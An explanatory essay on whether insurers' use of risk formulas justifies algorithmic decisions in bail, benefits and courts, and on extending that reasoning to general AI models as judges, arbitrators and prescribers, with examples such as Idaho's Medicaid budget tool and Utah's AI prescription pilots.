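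Wang and colleagues also say that a government's decisions need more justification than a private company's, and that any decision needs more if people cannot avoid it, if it has severe consequences, or if it imposes a burden instead of granting an opportunity. Someone who accepts these standards can approve of a formula in car insurance and reject a similar one in court without being inconsistent.

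In their example, an imaginary state licenses teenage drivers by predicted risk. Families move to richer neighborhoods to improve their scores, teenagers who pass drive less carefully because they believe they are safe, and those who fail can't find out why. Car insurers already use such forecasts to charge young drivers more. But a teenager predicted to be high-risk can still drive if the family pays the premium, whereas the state would deny that teenager a license.

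### How sure a decision maker has to be

Nobody can decide when to act on a risk score from the score alone, even if it is perfectly calibrated. Kleinberg and colleagues noted in their New York bail study that getting value from predictions requires being clear about what the decision maker stands to gain and lose.

Let *p* be the predicted risk that someone will do harm. Let C1 be the cost of acting against a person who would have done none, and C2 the cost of failing to act against a person who does. If correct decisions cost nothing, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C1, and not acting has an expected cost of *p* × C2. Acting is better when

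(1 − *p*) × C1 < *p* × C2

Adding *p* × C1 to both sides gives C1 < *p* × (C1 + C2), so the decision maker should act when

*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If a lender earns 10 on a good loan and loses 90 on a bad one, the threshold for refusing a loan is a default risk of 10 / (10 + 90), or 10 percent, because at that risk nine good loans earn 90 and the tenth loses 90. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a more general formula and warns against measuring gains and losses from different starting points. A lender that counted the 10 twice, as profit on a good loan and as a penalty for refusing it, would set its threshold at 20 / 110, or 18 percent, and make loans that lose money on average.

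It can make sense to act on a small risk when acting wrongly does little harm. In Elkan's example of card payments, a bank earns 2 percent on an honest purchase and loses the whole amount on a fraudulent one. Refusing an honest purchase costs the bank another $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. For a $1,000 purchase, the cost of wrongly refusing (C1) is $40 and the cost of wrongly approving (C2) is $1,020, which gives a threshold of about a 4 percent probability of fraud. The bank should refuse the purchase even if it is 95 percent likely to be honest, and the customer can usually pay another way.

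Confinement reverses these proportions. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a court follows that ratio and regards wrongful confinement as ten times as bad as a missed offense, it would confine someone only if the probability of an offense were above 10/11, or about 91 percent. Few predictions of crime reach that level. Even in the worst-scoring group of Burgess's parole table, only 76 percent of the men violated parole.

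*The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* explains that a 91 percent threshold does not guarantee ten missed offenses for each wrongful confinement. If every defendant had a 95 percent risk, the court would confine them all, making five wrongful confinements in every 100 cases and missing no offenses.

Suppose a court confines people whose risk of rearrest is 45 percent. Of every 100 people confined, 55 would not have been rearrested. If a wrongful confinement is ten times as bad as a missed rearrest, as Blackstone's ratio implies, those 55 mistakes count for 550, against 45 for the rearrests prevented. A rearrest might be for an offense as minor as shoplifting, yet the court could justify its policy only by treating a wrongful confinement as no more than about 0.8 times as bad as a missed rearrest.

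### Why a larger pool does not help

An insurer's errors can cancel out because they are all sums of money in the same accounts, but a court's errors fall on different people, and freeing one defendant does not compensate another for a needless year in jail.

Confining more people only makes the share confined needlessly easier to predict. If a state confines 100 people with a 45 percent risk, the number confined needlessly will usually be between 45 and 65. If it confines 10,000, the number will almost certainly be between 5,400 and 5,600. The state can therefore know in advance roughly how many people it will confine needlessly, because of the same law of averages that Burgess cited in favor of his table.

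Pooling does not help crime victims either. Someone assaulted by a released defendant is not compensated by the correct release of others. The failure of pooling is therefore not a complete argument against detention. It means a court has to weigh serious harms to different people, which an insurer setting a premium does not have to do.

### Weighing jail against crime

Megan Stevenson, one of the economists who studied Virginia's risk scores, and the law professor Sandra Mayson tried to measure those harms in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022). US law allows detention before trial when the government's interest in safety outweighs the defendant's interest in liberty. They take this to mean that detention must prevent more harm than it causes, and that the harm to the defendant must count in full because the law forbids punishing people before trial.

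In a survey, people judged how much time in jail would be as bad as being the victim of various crimes. The median answer was one day for a burglary, three days for a robbery and a month for an aggravated assault. Answers were similar across race, sex and class, and among people who had been in jail or been victims of crime. In *Common Law S4 Ep 7*, a University of Virginia School of Law podcast, host Risa Goluboff praised the survey for making people think of jail as something that could happen to them.

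These answers call for a stricter threshold than the earlier formula, which treats jailing a person who would have offended as costless. Before trial, the law presumes that person innocent too. If jail does harm J to everyone detained and the crime would do harm V, detention is worthwhile only when *p* × V is greater than J, or

*p* > J / V

The median respondent rated a month in jail as bad as being the victim of an aggravated assault. Even if a defendant were certain to commit the assault, detaining them for a month to prevent it would do as much harm as it avoided.

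Actual risks are far lower. In one study of COMPAS, defendants in the highest risk group had a 2.5 percent chance of rearrest for a violent offense within a month, so a court would have to jail forty of them for a month to prevent one such rearrest. By the median answer, jailing them does as much harm as forty aggravated assaults. Arrests understate crime, but even if police made an arrest for only one violent offense in four, the court would have to jail ten people for a month to prevent one offense. On a given day in 2017, US jails held almost 500,000 people awaiting trial, though some were there because they might flee or could not pay bail.

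The survey asks people to imagine a day in jail, which is different from spending one there, and its comparison leaves out the wider fear that crime and jail can each create. A murder also does far more harm than any crime mentioned here, so a much smaller risk of murder could justify detention. The hardest objection concerns blame. Many people would give less weight to the welfare of a man accused of threatening his wife than to hers. Stevenson and Mayson admit that weighing the two equally can seem unjust, but they find it hard to reconcile unequal weights with the presumption of innocence.

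After a conviction, that presumption no longer applies, so the results are less relevant to sentencing than to bail. But Bambauer and Roth (2021) used a similar survey to judge punishments, and their initial results suggest that some crimes routinely lead to sentences far out of proportion to the harm they cause.

### Paying people for wrongful detention

A state could try to restore the comparison with insurance by compensating the people it detains. Taxpayers would then share the cost of errors, much as policyholders share the cost of fires. This has a precedent outside insurance, since a government that takes someone's land for a road normally has to pay for it, even though the owner did nothing wrong.

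The state could not pay only the false positives, because nobody can tell which detained people would have stayed out of trouble. It would have to pay everyone it detained to prevent crime, or at least everyone whom a court did not later convict. The second option would still miss some false positives, since a person can be guilty of the original charge and pose no further danger. Courts already compensate some people in another way, by subtracting time spent in jail before trial from their sentence, but this does not help people who are acquitted or whose charges are dropped.

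Paying everyone it detains would give the state a reason to choose its threshold carefully. At $5,000 for a month in jail, preventing one violent rearrest in COMPAS's highest risk group would cost $200,000 in payments. Officials might decide this was worth it, or spend the money on supervision or rides to court instead. At present, the people in jail bear most of the harm of detention, so it does not appear in the state's budget.

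Even if the state paid detainees, money would be a poor substitute for some of their losses. It can replace lost wages, but it may not restore a job or custody of a child. Life insurance also pays for a loss that cannot be undone, but the insurer did not cause the death. Paying detainees also would not show that detention reduced crime in the long run, so the state would still need evidence of detention's effects.

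Compensation works better for milder errors. A benefit office that wrongly delays a claim can pay what it owes with interest, and can avoid most of the harm by continuing to pay while it checks.

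## Consent, exit and the chance to contest

Even if a state compensated everyone it wrongly detained, it would still be imposing decisions on people who never agreed to them. Insurers can say that their customers did agree, because someone who wants car insurance applies for it, sees a price, and can refuse it or try another company. A defendant who gets a bad risk score cannot choose another court. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) makes a similar distinction between lenders, insurers and employers, which people usually deal with by choice, and child protection and welfare agencies, where they have little or no choice. According to this contract argument, formulas are acceptable in insurance because customers consent to them, so the precedent does not extend to the state.

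### How much consent the precedent contains

The contract argument overstates how freely people deal with insurers and lenders. Nearly every US state requires drivers to carry liability insurance, so drivers can choose between insurers but must give up driving to avoid them all. Credit bureaus build their files from lenders' reports without asking borrowers first. Changing lenders may not help a borrower with a low score, because the next lender may use the same score, as US mortgage lenders did after 1995.

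Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, hold that consent counts only if it is informed and voluntary. It is not voluntary if there is only one provider, if every provider uses an algorithmic system, or if the alternatives are out of reach, such as when the nearest school without algorithmic admissions is too far away. Poorer people have the fewest alternatives, so their consent is the most doubtful. Consent to a formula is also rarely informed. A policyholder agrees to a stated price, usually without knowing how the insurer calculated it.

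What insurance and credit mostly offer is exit, the chance to go elsewhere, and the amount of it varies:

| Decision | Can the person do without it? | Can the person try someone else? |
|---|---|---|
| Life insurance | Usually | Yes |
| Car insurance | Only by not driving | Yes |
| Mortgage | By renting | Yes, but the next lender may use the same score |
| Welfare benefit | Only by giving up the money | Rarely |
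| Bail, sentencing or child protection | No | No |

A proponent of the argument from precedent could reply that if insurance is acceptable with so little consent, the state may not need consent either. But states that make car insurance compulsory also regulate insurers' rates and have schemes to find cover for drivers whom ordinary insurers refuse. These protections take the place of consent, and the state needs a substitute for it too when it decides by formula.

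### When many institutions share a score

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman explain why exit matters so much. They begin with a concession. An employer who hires only people who enjoy puns is acting arbitrarily, since the rule does not serve the employer's own aims, but they argue that this does not in itself wrong the people turned away. Employers have no duty to applicants to pursue their own interests efficiently. (Refusing people because of their race does wrong them, but for a different reason.)

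When many employers or lenders use the same rule, they reject the same people every time. Shutting someone out of most jobs or loans does enough harm to need a justification. An arbitrary rule has no justification, and even an accurate rule may not have a sufficient one, because its accuracy mainly benefits the employer or lender.

Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10 percent of the applicants who would have repaid. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse the same good applicant is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If they all use the same score and cut-off, the chance is one in ten. Each lender is equally accurate in both cases, so testing one lender's formula would not reveal the difference.

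Breaking up a monopoly might not solve this, because formulas that different companies trained on the same data can make the same mistakes. Several formulas are often about equally accurate but wrong about different people, so Creel and Hellman suggest that a company could pick one of them at random for each applicant. One advantage of a shared score is that when a borrower gets a bureau to correct an error, the correction reaches every lender that uses the file. But this does not help someone whose file is accurate if the formula is still wrong about them.

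A state that gives all its judges the same score creates a similar risk for anyone who comes before the courts more than once. Picking formulas at random would be hard to justify there, because two defendants with identical records could get different scores by chance, although chance already has some effect on which judge a defendant gets. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* notes that US law often requires government decisions to have a rational basis partly because people cannot take their case to another decision maker. In court, the chance to contest a score therefore has to provide the protection that borrowers get from a choice of lenders.

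### Who is entitled to decide

Stone and Mittelstadt ask what entitles someone to decide about other people by formula at all. Their argument runs:

1. Deciding about people is a form of power, and among free and equal people, anyone who holds power needs to be entitled to it.
2. Accuracy, fairness, efficiency and expertise show how well someone uses power, not whether they are entitled to it. Being a better investor than your friend does not entitle you to manage your friend's money.
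3. An automated system can create new power by bringing in new parties, such as a software company, or by changing what officials can do. This power needs its own justification, even if the officials were already entitled to decide.
4. Consent rarely provides one when the stakes are high.
5. Reasons that every reasonable person could accept may settle basic constitutional questions, but not detailed ones, such as how many false positives to accept in order to prevent a crime.
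6. Democratic authorization is more promising, because it gives citizens equal influence even when they disagree. Legislators can set the limits and leave the technical work to experts.

Insurance is the example for the last step of the argument. The law authorizes insurers to sell policies, specifies how much capital they must hold and forbids some kinds of discrimination, but leaves individual premiums to the companies. On this account, insurers' right to set prices comes partly from public law, not only from contracts with customers. That authorization covers selling insurance, so a court or welfare agency needs a separate law that covers what its formula does.

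Step 2 may separate expertise from entitlement too sharply. Calo and Citron (2020), in *The Automated Administrative State*, argue that legislatures give agencies power largely because of their expertise, so officials who do not understand their own software weaken their claim to that power. Stone and Mittelstadt answer that this objection still concerns how well officials decide. But if a legislature granted power because of an agency's expertise, the loss of that expertise is at least a reason to reconsider the grant.

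Authorization by law is not enough either. A court struck down the statute that authorized the Dutch fraud detection system SyRI. Many of the people courts and welfare agencies score also have little political influence, and most US states do not let prisoners vote. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that such inequality makes authorization less legitimate, but think imperfect authorization is still worth having. People also need protections that do not depend on winning a vote, such as notice, reasons for the decision and a hearing.

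### One man's disability benefit

In the United States, the constitutional guarantee of due process requires the government to use fair procedures when it takes away someone's liberty or property, including benefits to which the person is legally entitled. To decide how much procedure is due, courts use a test from the Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reprints. They weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost. As a rough formula, a safeguard is worth requiring if

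reduction in the chance of error × harm from an error > cost of the safeguard

Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968 because of anxiety and back trouble. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him it had tentatively concluded that he was no longer disabled. He wrote back to dispute part of its account of his condition, but the agency did not change its mind, and his benefits stopped that summer. He could still have had a hearing after that, but he argued that the Constitution required one before his benefits stopped, as the Court had ruled for welfare payments in 1970.

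The Court considered each factor in turn:

- **His interest.** Eldridge would get full back pay if he won, so he stood to lose only the use of the money while he waited. That could take more than a year. The Court recognized that this might cause real hardship, but less than for people on welfare, who by definition had little else to live on.
- **The risk of error.** The decision rested mainly on medical reports, which doctors can put in writing. Eldridge could also see his file, learn the agency's reasons and reply to them. People who appealed to a hearing won 58.6 percent of the time by one count, but the overall reversal rate was only 3.3 percent by another. The Court did not treat these figures as decisive, partly because people could submit new evidence when they appealed.
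- **The government's interest.** Holding hearings first, and paying benefits in the meantime, would use money that might otherwise go to other people in need.

In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), the US Supreme Court ruled that Eldridge was not entitled to a hearing before his disability benefits were stopped. The ruling gives only limited support to automated benefit cuts, because the Court relied on his access to the evidence and the agency's reasons. An agency that cannot explain its formula's result does not offer claimants the same protection.

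### What it costs to challenge a formula

Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, found that automated benefit systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the steps behind each decision, so their notices could not properly explain it. Hearing officers also tend to presume that a computer is right, and this bias does not require them to step aside as a financial stake in the case would.

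An expert could examine the code, but a court applying the *Mathews* test to one claimant would probably find that too expensive. Citron argues that this approach counts the expert's full cost but only a fraction of the benefit. Each hearing costs about the same, whereas a corrected program gets later cases right at almost no extra cost. The court should therefore compare the expert's fee with the errors avoided in all the cases the program will decide.

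A dispute over Medicaid in Idaho supports her argument. The state used software to set annual care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, adjusting a base figure according to answers on a form. For one woman, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation. After the state cut budgets in 2011, some of these adults sued. The ACLU of Idaho, which represents them, says in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. According to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), an appeals court ruled that notices of budget cuts must give the reasons for the cut and mention the right to a hearing.

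The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes problems that emerged once lawyers could examine the tool. Officials had started with 3,512 people's records, but errors and gaps left only 733 usable. They estimated that 10 to 15 percent of people might be getting too little, but never checked how many were. Staff had once reconsidered some budgets and raised 62 percent of them, but the state abolished that step. That figure covers only the budgets staff reviewed, so it does not mean that most budgets were too low. A hearing officer could send a case back to the official who had decided it, but could not change the budget. The court held that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", as the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans* reports.

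The court awarded the claimants $400,234 in legal fees for four years of work. That is about sixteen times the base figure in the example, so spending it to correct one person's budget would not have made sense. But the program had some 3,600 participants, so the fees came to about $111 per participant.

After the ruling, a settlement required the state to let people see whatever parts of the assessment they needed to challenge a cut. The state then chose a new assessment, whose owner sold the scoring manual on its website but would not let claimants see it "under any circumstances". In a second *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023), the court found that due process might require the state to give claimants access to the manual when they appeal. The ACLU says that Idaho still has no fair replacement. A private supplier was trying to limit what people could use to challenge a public decision,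 which is the kind of new power that Stone and Mittelstadt have in mind.

A hearing is less useful against a forecast than against an estimate of present need. A prisoner can correct a mistake in his record, or point to a fact the formula leaves out. But if his record is accurate and his risk score is 45 percent, he cannot prove that he is one of the 55 in 100 who would stay out of trouble. He can only challenge the formula, the target or the threshold, which few people can do alone. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) therefore want regulators to test scoring systems and individuals to have a chance to challenge bad decisions.

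### Whether a human reviewer helps

Many laws try to protect people by requiring a human to review or make the decision. European regulators have advised that anyone who reviews an automated decision under the GDPR must have the authority and competence to change it. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act calls for overseers who understand the system's limits, know that people tend to rely too much on computers, and can disregard or reverse the system's output. Idaho's hearing officers would not have met the European regulators' standard, because they could not change a budget.

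Reviewers with the authority to overrule a computer may still defer to it. In a flight simulation that the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues reported in 1999, people with a reliable but imperfect automated aid missed events that people without one noticed, and some followed its advice when accurate instruments contradicted it. But in three experiments in the Netherlands, including one with civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no evidence that people deferred more to an algorithm than to a human expert giving the same advice. The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them more cautious.

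Other reviewers pay too little attention to the formula, as caseworkers in Colorado did when they dismissed or misread child protection scores. The policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He also warned that the policies can make a faulty system look acceptable. Review seems most useful when the reviewer has information the formula leaves out, and the time and power to act on it. Citron suggests training hearing officers about their bias toward computers and requiring them to explain in detail how much they relied on the computer's result.

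Defenders of sentencing scores point out that a published formula can also be easier to challenge than a person's hunch. A lawyer can correct one fact and run the formula again, or test it on thousands of old cases, but cannot do either with a judge. If Idaho's care managers had set each budget by personal judgment, the claimants would have had much more trouble showing that one fault affected everyone. But Idaho's claimants had to fight for access to the formula, and Loomis never got access to the one used in his case.

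### Which automated decisions people accept

In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, Americans found an algorithm no more acceptable in finance than in parole or hiring. Of the four uses described, 42 percent considered a risk score for parole acceptable, 41 percent the automated screening of résumés, 32 percent the automated analysis of video interviews, and 31 percent a personal finance score. The finance score used many kinds of consumer data, so the survey did not measure opinion of ordinary credit scores. But the result fits Kiviat's finding that people care about which data a company uses, even when the data predict well.

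People are more willing to let AI look for wrongdoing. In a 2025 Pew survey, 70 percent of Americans thought AI should play at least a small role in searching for fraud in benefit claims, and 61 percent in identifying crime suspects. Pew did not specify what would happen to the people flagged, and someone might support using AI to select claims for checking but not to stop payments.

Stone and Mittelstadt warn against treating public acceptance as proof that an institution is entitled to make decisions. People tend to stop questioning institutions they deal with every day, and they may think computers are more objective than they are. Some of the public acceptance of premiums and credit scores that the argument from precedent relies on may therefore come from familiarity, which doesn't show that these practices are justified.

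## What the precedent licenses for advanced AI

Unlike an insurer's table or a court's checklist, which answers one question, a general AI model such as OpenAI's GPT-5 can answer almost any written question, including whether to grant bail, renew a prescription or rule for the plaintiff. Anyone who wants a model to make such decisions could cite the risk scores that courts already use, just as supporters of those scores cited insurance.

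### From a table to a general model

Burgess's parole table had a stated target, 21 fixed factors and a record of how often men with each score had violated parole. A general-purpose AI model may have none of these for a given decision. Its developer trained it to predict text and then to give answers that people or automatic checks rated highly. The user decides what information to include, and a change in wording can change the answer. The model may put a prisoner's risk of reoffending at 30 percent when nobody has counted how many prisoners given that estimate went on to reoffend.

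When a model reads a case file and gives a verdict, it is doing something closer to clinical judgment. This does not meet Dawes, Faust and Meehl's definition of actuarial judgment, because the model combines the facts without a fixed rule that anyone has derived from outcomes. The insurers' record and the 136 studies comparing experts with formulas therefore do not cover such models.

An agency can bring a model closer to the actuarial precedent by having it estimate the probability of a recorded event, such as a missed hearing, and validating the estimates on past cases. It can also use the model only to extract facts from a file, then combine those facts with a formula. The pathologists who studied Hodgkin's disease were better at rating the features of a slide than at combining their ratings, and the same might be true of a model.

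A validation applies only to the version of the model that was tested. If a court needs two years to find out who is rearrested, and the developer replaces its model every six months, the court will be using the fifth version by the time it has results for the first. Illinois's parole table went out of date because parolees' behavior changed, but in this case the model changes too.

The court can at least run each new version on thousands of old cases within days, which it could not do with a new judge. However, the court knows how defendants behaved only if judges released them. The model may also have learned the results of published cases in training, a problem that Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, call contamination.

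If many courts use one model, they share its errors, as lenders do when they use the same credit score. When human judges interpret a rule differently, their rulings conflict, and an appeals court can settle the matter. A shared model can misapply the rule the same way in every court, leaving no conflicting rulings to reveal the error.

Comparing several models would reveal some of these errors. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, found that a model agreed with itself 86 percent of the time in repeated trials, while different models agreed 76 percent of the time. A court could refer cases to a person when the models disagree, though models that agree may still be making the same mistake.

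### What a model can do that a table cannot

General models can use information that tables leave out. The pneumonia index gives a low score to a young man with dangerously low oxygen, but a model that reads his whole chart can account for how ill he is. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that machine learning improves most on older methods when it has rich data such as text, sound or video, whereas criminal risk tools mostly use a few facts such as age and past crimes. Case files may contain useful information that those tools don't use, though perhaps less than people hope, since thousands of extra variables barely improved forecasts in the Fragile Families Challenge.

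A model can also generate reasons for its answer. Like judges' reasons, these may not reflect what produced the decision. In a war crimes experiment, sympathy for the defendant affected federal judges' rulings, but Posner and Saran note that the judges' written reasons never mentioned it. A tester can change the defendant's nationality, run the case through a model again and see whether the verdict changes.

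*LLMs on Trial* (2025) proposes three tests of this kind for sentencing. The first checks whether a model gives similar offenders different sentences, the second whether the differences consistently favor some kinds of people, and the third whether the model matches judges' actual sentences more closely for some people than for others. Developers can run such tests before a model decides anything about a real person. But the third test uses past sentences as the right answers, so it measures how well the model imitates judges.

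### Language models as judges

Posner and Saran repeated the war crimes experiment, originally run on 31 US federal judges, with GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model when they began. The case was an appeal by a military chief convicted of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The experiment varied whether an earlier ruling supported the conviction or its reversal, and whether the defendant was a remorseful Croat who had worked for reconciliation or a Serb who had mocked the tribunal. The model decided each of the four versions 25 times, using summaries of the trial judgment and the earlier ruling because the full texts were too long for it.

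When the earlier ruling supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction 100 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for law students who had taken the same test and 40 percent for judges. Overall, the model and the students followed precedent and disregarded the defendant's character, while the judges were swayed by his character and gave precedent little weight. When precedent called for reversal, the model followed it less reliably than the students did.

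In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) then gave GPT-5 a more ordinary dispute. A woman badly hurt in a car crash had suffered $750,000 worth of pain, disfigurement and similar harm. She could collect all of it under Nebraska law but only $250,000 under Kansas law, and the court had to decide which applied. A court in Wyoming had to use the law of the state where the crash happened. A court in South Dakota had to use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment's designers took to be the state where both people lived.

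GPT-5 chose the correct law in all 200 runs. The 61 federal judges who took the same test were right 52 percent of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also got everything right, and some older models did slightly worse than the judges.

The judges tended to err by not applying Kansas law, which was correct in 46 percent of their cases but which they applied in only 31 percent. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges thought it unjust to limit a badly injured woman's compensation, and note that the supreme courts of 14 states have struck down similar limits. The judges avoided Kansas law most often under South Dakota's vaguer standard, which arguably gave them room to do so. Some of their "errors" may therefore have been lawful uses of discretion.

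The 200 runs also covered only eight versions of one case, which its designers wrote to have a right answer. Neither the judges nor the model had to decide which witness to believe or how long a sentence should be. The task also involved no forecast, so insurance is not a precedent for it. Supporters of AI judges argue instead that courts should treat like cases alike, and that the human judges did little better than a coin flip.

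Posner and Saran don't conclude that the model is the better judge. The students followed precedent too, and few people would want them as judges. Judges sometimes improve the law by resisting rules that produce unjust results, and a model that always follows the rules would not do this. But the driver in the case, who would have to pay about half of the $750,000 himself, could reasonably prefer a court that applied the law as written.

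Models have done worse when quality is a matter of judgment. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that GPT-4o graded a written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal more generously than the official examiners and missed many of the legal and logical weaknesses they found. Newer models may be stricter, but researchers testing them would still have to use the examiners' opinions as the standard. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that rearrest is a fairly clear benchmark, whereas the correctness of a legal opinion or the right amount of damages is much harder to measure.

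### An AI arbitrator and a proposed ban

In arbitration, the two sides in a dispute agree to have someone outside the courts decide it. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced an AI system for two-party construction disputes that need no live testimony. The system drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator reviews it before it becomes final. According to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025), the developers trained the system on more than 1,500 earlier construction decisions.

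The system therefore imitates arbitrators, and no later event will show whether its decisions were right. Its main safeguards are the parties' agreement, the human review and the narrow range of disputes. These are sensible limits, but the association began to extend the system before the system had a track record. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had issued no decisions by March 2026 and that the association expected to add other types of case later that year.

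That same month, the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched a simulator that uses the same reasoning to show one party how an arbitrator might decide. The simulator's answer isn't binding, so a mistake does less harm. But a wrong answer could still lead a party to settle for too little, and the association had no decisions in real disputes to show how reliable the simulator was.

India's Supreme Court has proposed much stricter limits. *Fifty-Seven Million Cases* (rawveg, 2026) describes draft regulations, dated June 3, 2026, that would bar AI from deciding cases, choosing sentences or scoring risk of any kind, including the risk of reoffending. No authority could relax these bans, but courts could still use AI for scheduling, transcription, translation and legal research.

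The ban on risk scores would rule out even a well-validated forecast of who will miss a hearing. India also has more than 56 million pending cases, and some people wait decades to be heard. Without an AI decision, they may get no decision for years, and comparisons of a model with a judge leave out that delay. The permitted uses might shorten the wait without handing any judgments to AI, but no one knows by how much.

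### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah lets AI make a few medical decisions under supervision and records how well it performs. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signaled that it would not intervene.

Utah began with prescription renewals by the company Doctronic. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a list of 192 drugs for conditions such as diabetes and depression. Doctors check the AI's decisions for the first 250 patients as it makes them, and for the next 1,000 afterward. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal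 in 72 percent of cases and doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. The sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic.

The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected that the state had not consulted it and that each prescription renewal is a chance to adjust the dose and check for side effects. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that companies must submit detailed safety plans and that a limited pilot lets the state collect data and report to the legislature.

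In fall 2026 Utah went further and let an AI from Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, gives a starting price of $4.99 a month. The service is for adults without severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains that the AI uses photographs of the face and medical information to choose among approved treatments, all of which go on the skin. Human review loosens in stages:

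| Stage | What a doctor does |
|---|---|
| First, limited to 100 patients | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
| Second, covering 500 patients | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them |
| Third | Reviews a sample every week |

Even a perfect record over 500 patients would prove only a limited amount. If the AI seriously harms a share *p* of patients, the chance of seeing no serious harm among 500 is

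(1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰

which is about 5 percent when *p* is 0.6 percent. A clean record would therefore make a rate above roughly one in 170 unlikely. But if the true rate were one in 1,000, the record would still be clean about 61 percent of the time. That may be good enough for acne creams, but not for a drug that can kill when the dose is wrong.

The pilot's value also depends on what the state measures. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its AI's recommendations in real cases. This figure shows how closely the AI matches clinicians, but not whether patients' skin improved. Utah could learn more by following up with patients after a few months and comparing them with similar people who saw a doctor.

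### What would stop the next extension

A company could cite a successful acne pilot when it asks to prescribe something riskier. Utah's pilots have already moved from renewals to first prescriptions, and the number of patients whose prescriptions a doctor checks in advance fell from 250 to 100. The lower number is defensible because acne creams are safer than many of the 192 drugs in the renewal pilot, but that reason would not apply to a riskier drug.

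The state approved two other pilots around the same time, one for more renewals and one for pelvic floor therapy. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that all three new programs could eventually provide care without human review. Nolla Health (2025) had already announced plans for apps that treat other conditions.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months, covers only the services in Nolla's proposal and states that Utah does not endorse the technology. It also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to limit its liability for harm the AI causes. But the company and the state can change the proposal by signing an amendment, so the limit on services depends heavily on what evidence officials ask for before they sign.

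Officials could apply the reasoning from the British snail case, in which a precedent applied only where the reasons for it also applied. The acne pilot is tolerable because the drugs are fairly safe, patients can see whether their skin improves, and they can go to a doctor instead. Officials could reasonably cite it in support of a pilot for another mild skin condition, which would share those features. A pilot for antidepressants should need its own evidence and a longer review because it would not share them.

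Such evidence is scarce. Hughes (2026), in *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, reports that Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, thinks the industry's biggest obstacle is proving that its tools work. State pilots could supply some of this proof if the states publish failures as well as successes.

### Limits by domain, role or results

The EU's AI Act sets limits mostly by domain. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit, public benefits, law enforcement, and systems that help courts or arbitrators apply the law. Most duties for these systems were originally due to begin on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. The act's ban on predicting crime from profiling alone is already in force, but it does not cover systems that help a person assess verifiable facts linked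 to a crime.

With a list of domains, companies know in advance which products will face scrutiny. The list works less well for general models, because classification depends on a system's intended purpose. A developer may sell a model as a writing assistant, and a court clerk may then paste a case file into it and ask who should win. Under the act, whoever changes the purpose can become responsible, but regulators first have to find out about the change.

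A state can also limit AI systems according to the role they play in a decision, as Utah may soon do. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law that the state published on November 24, 2026. The draft distinguishes systems that only assist a clinician, systems that act under an approved protocol before a clinician reviews the result, and systems that diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review. Only the first group could operate without a temporary agreement with the state.

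Under the draft, review is not meaningful if the clinician checks only a sample of outputs, checks them after they have reached the patient, or has too many cases, too little time or too little information. By this standard, Nolla's AI works without meaningful review after its first 100 patients. Coverage denials that a doctor signs in a second or two would also fail the standard.

Reviewers may also defer to a model for fear of being sued. In a study that Nonalgorithmic cites, 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a patient's brain bleed. When the story involved no AI, 56.3 percent sided with the patient, compared with 72.9 percent when an AI had flagged the bleed. The share fell to 48.8 percent when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. Publishing a model's error rate could therefore make disagreeing with it legally safer for doctors.

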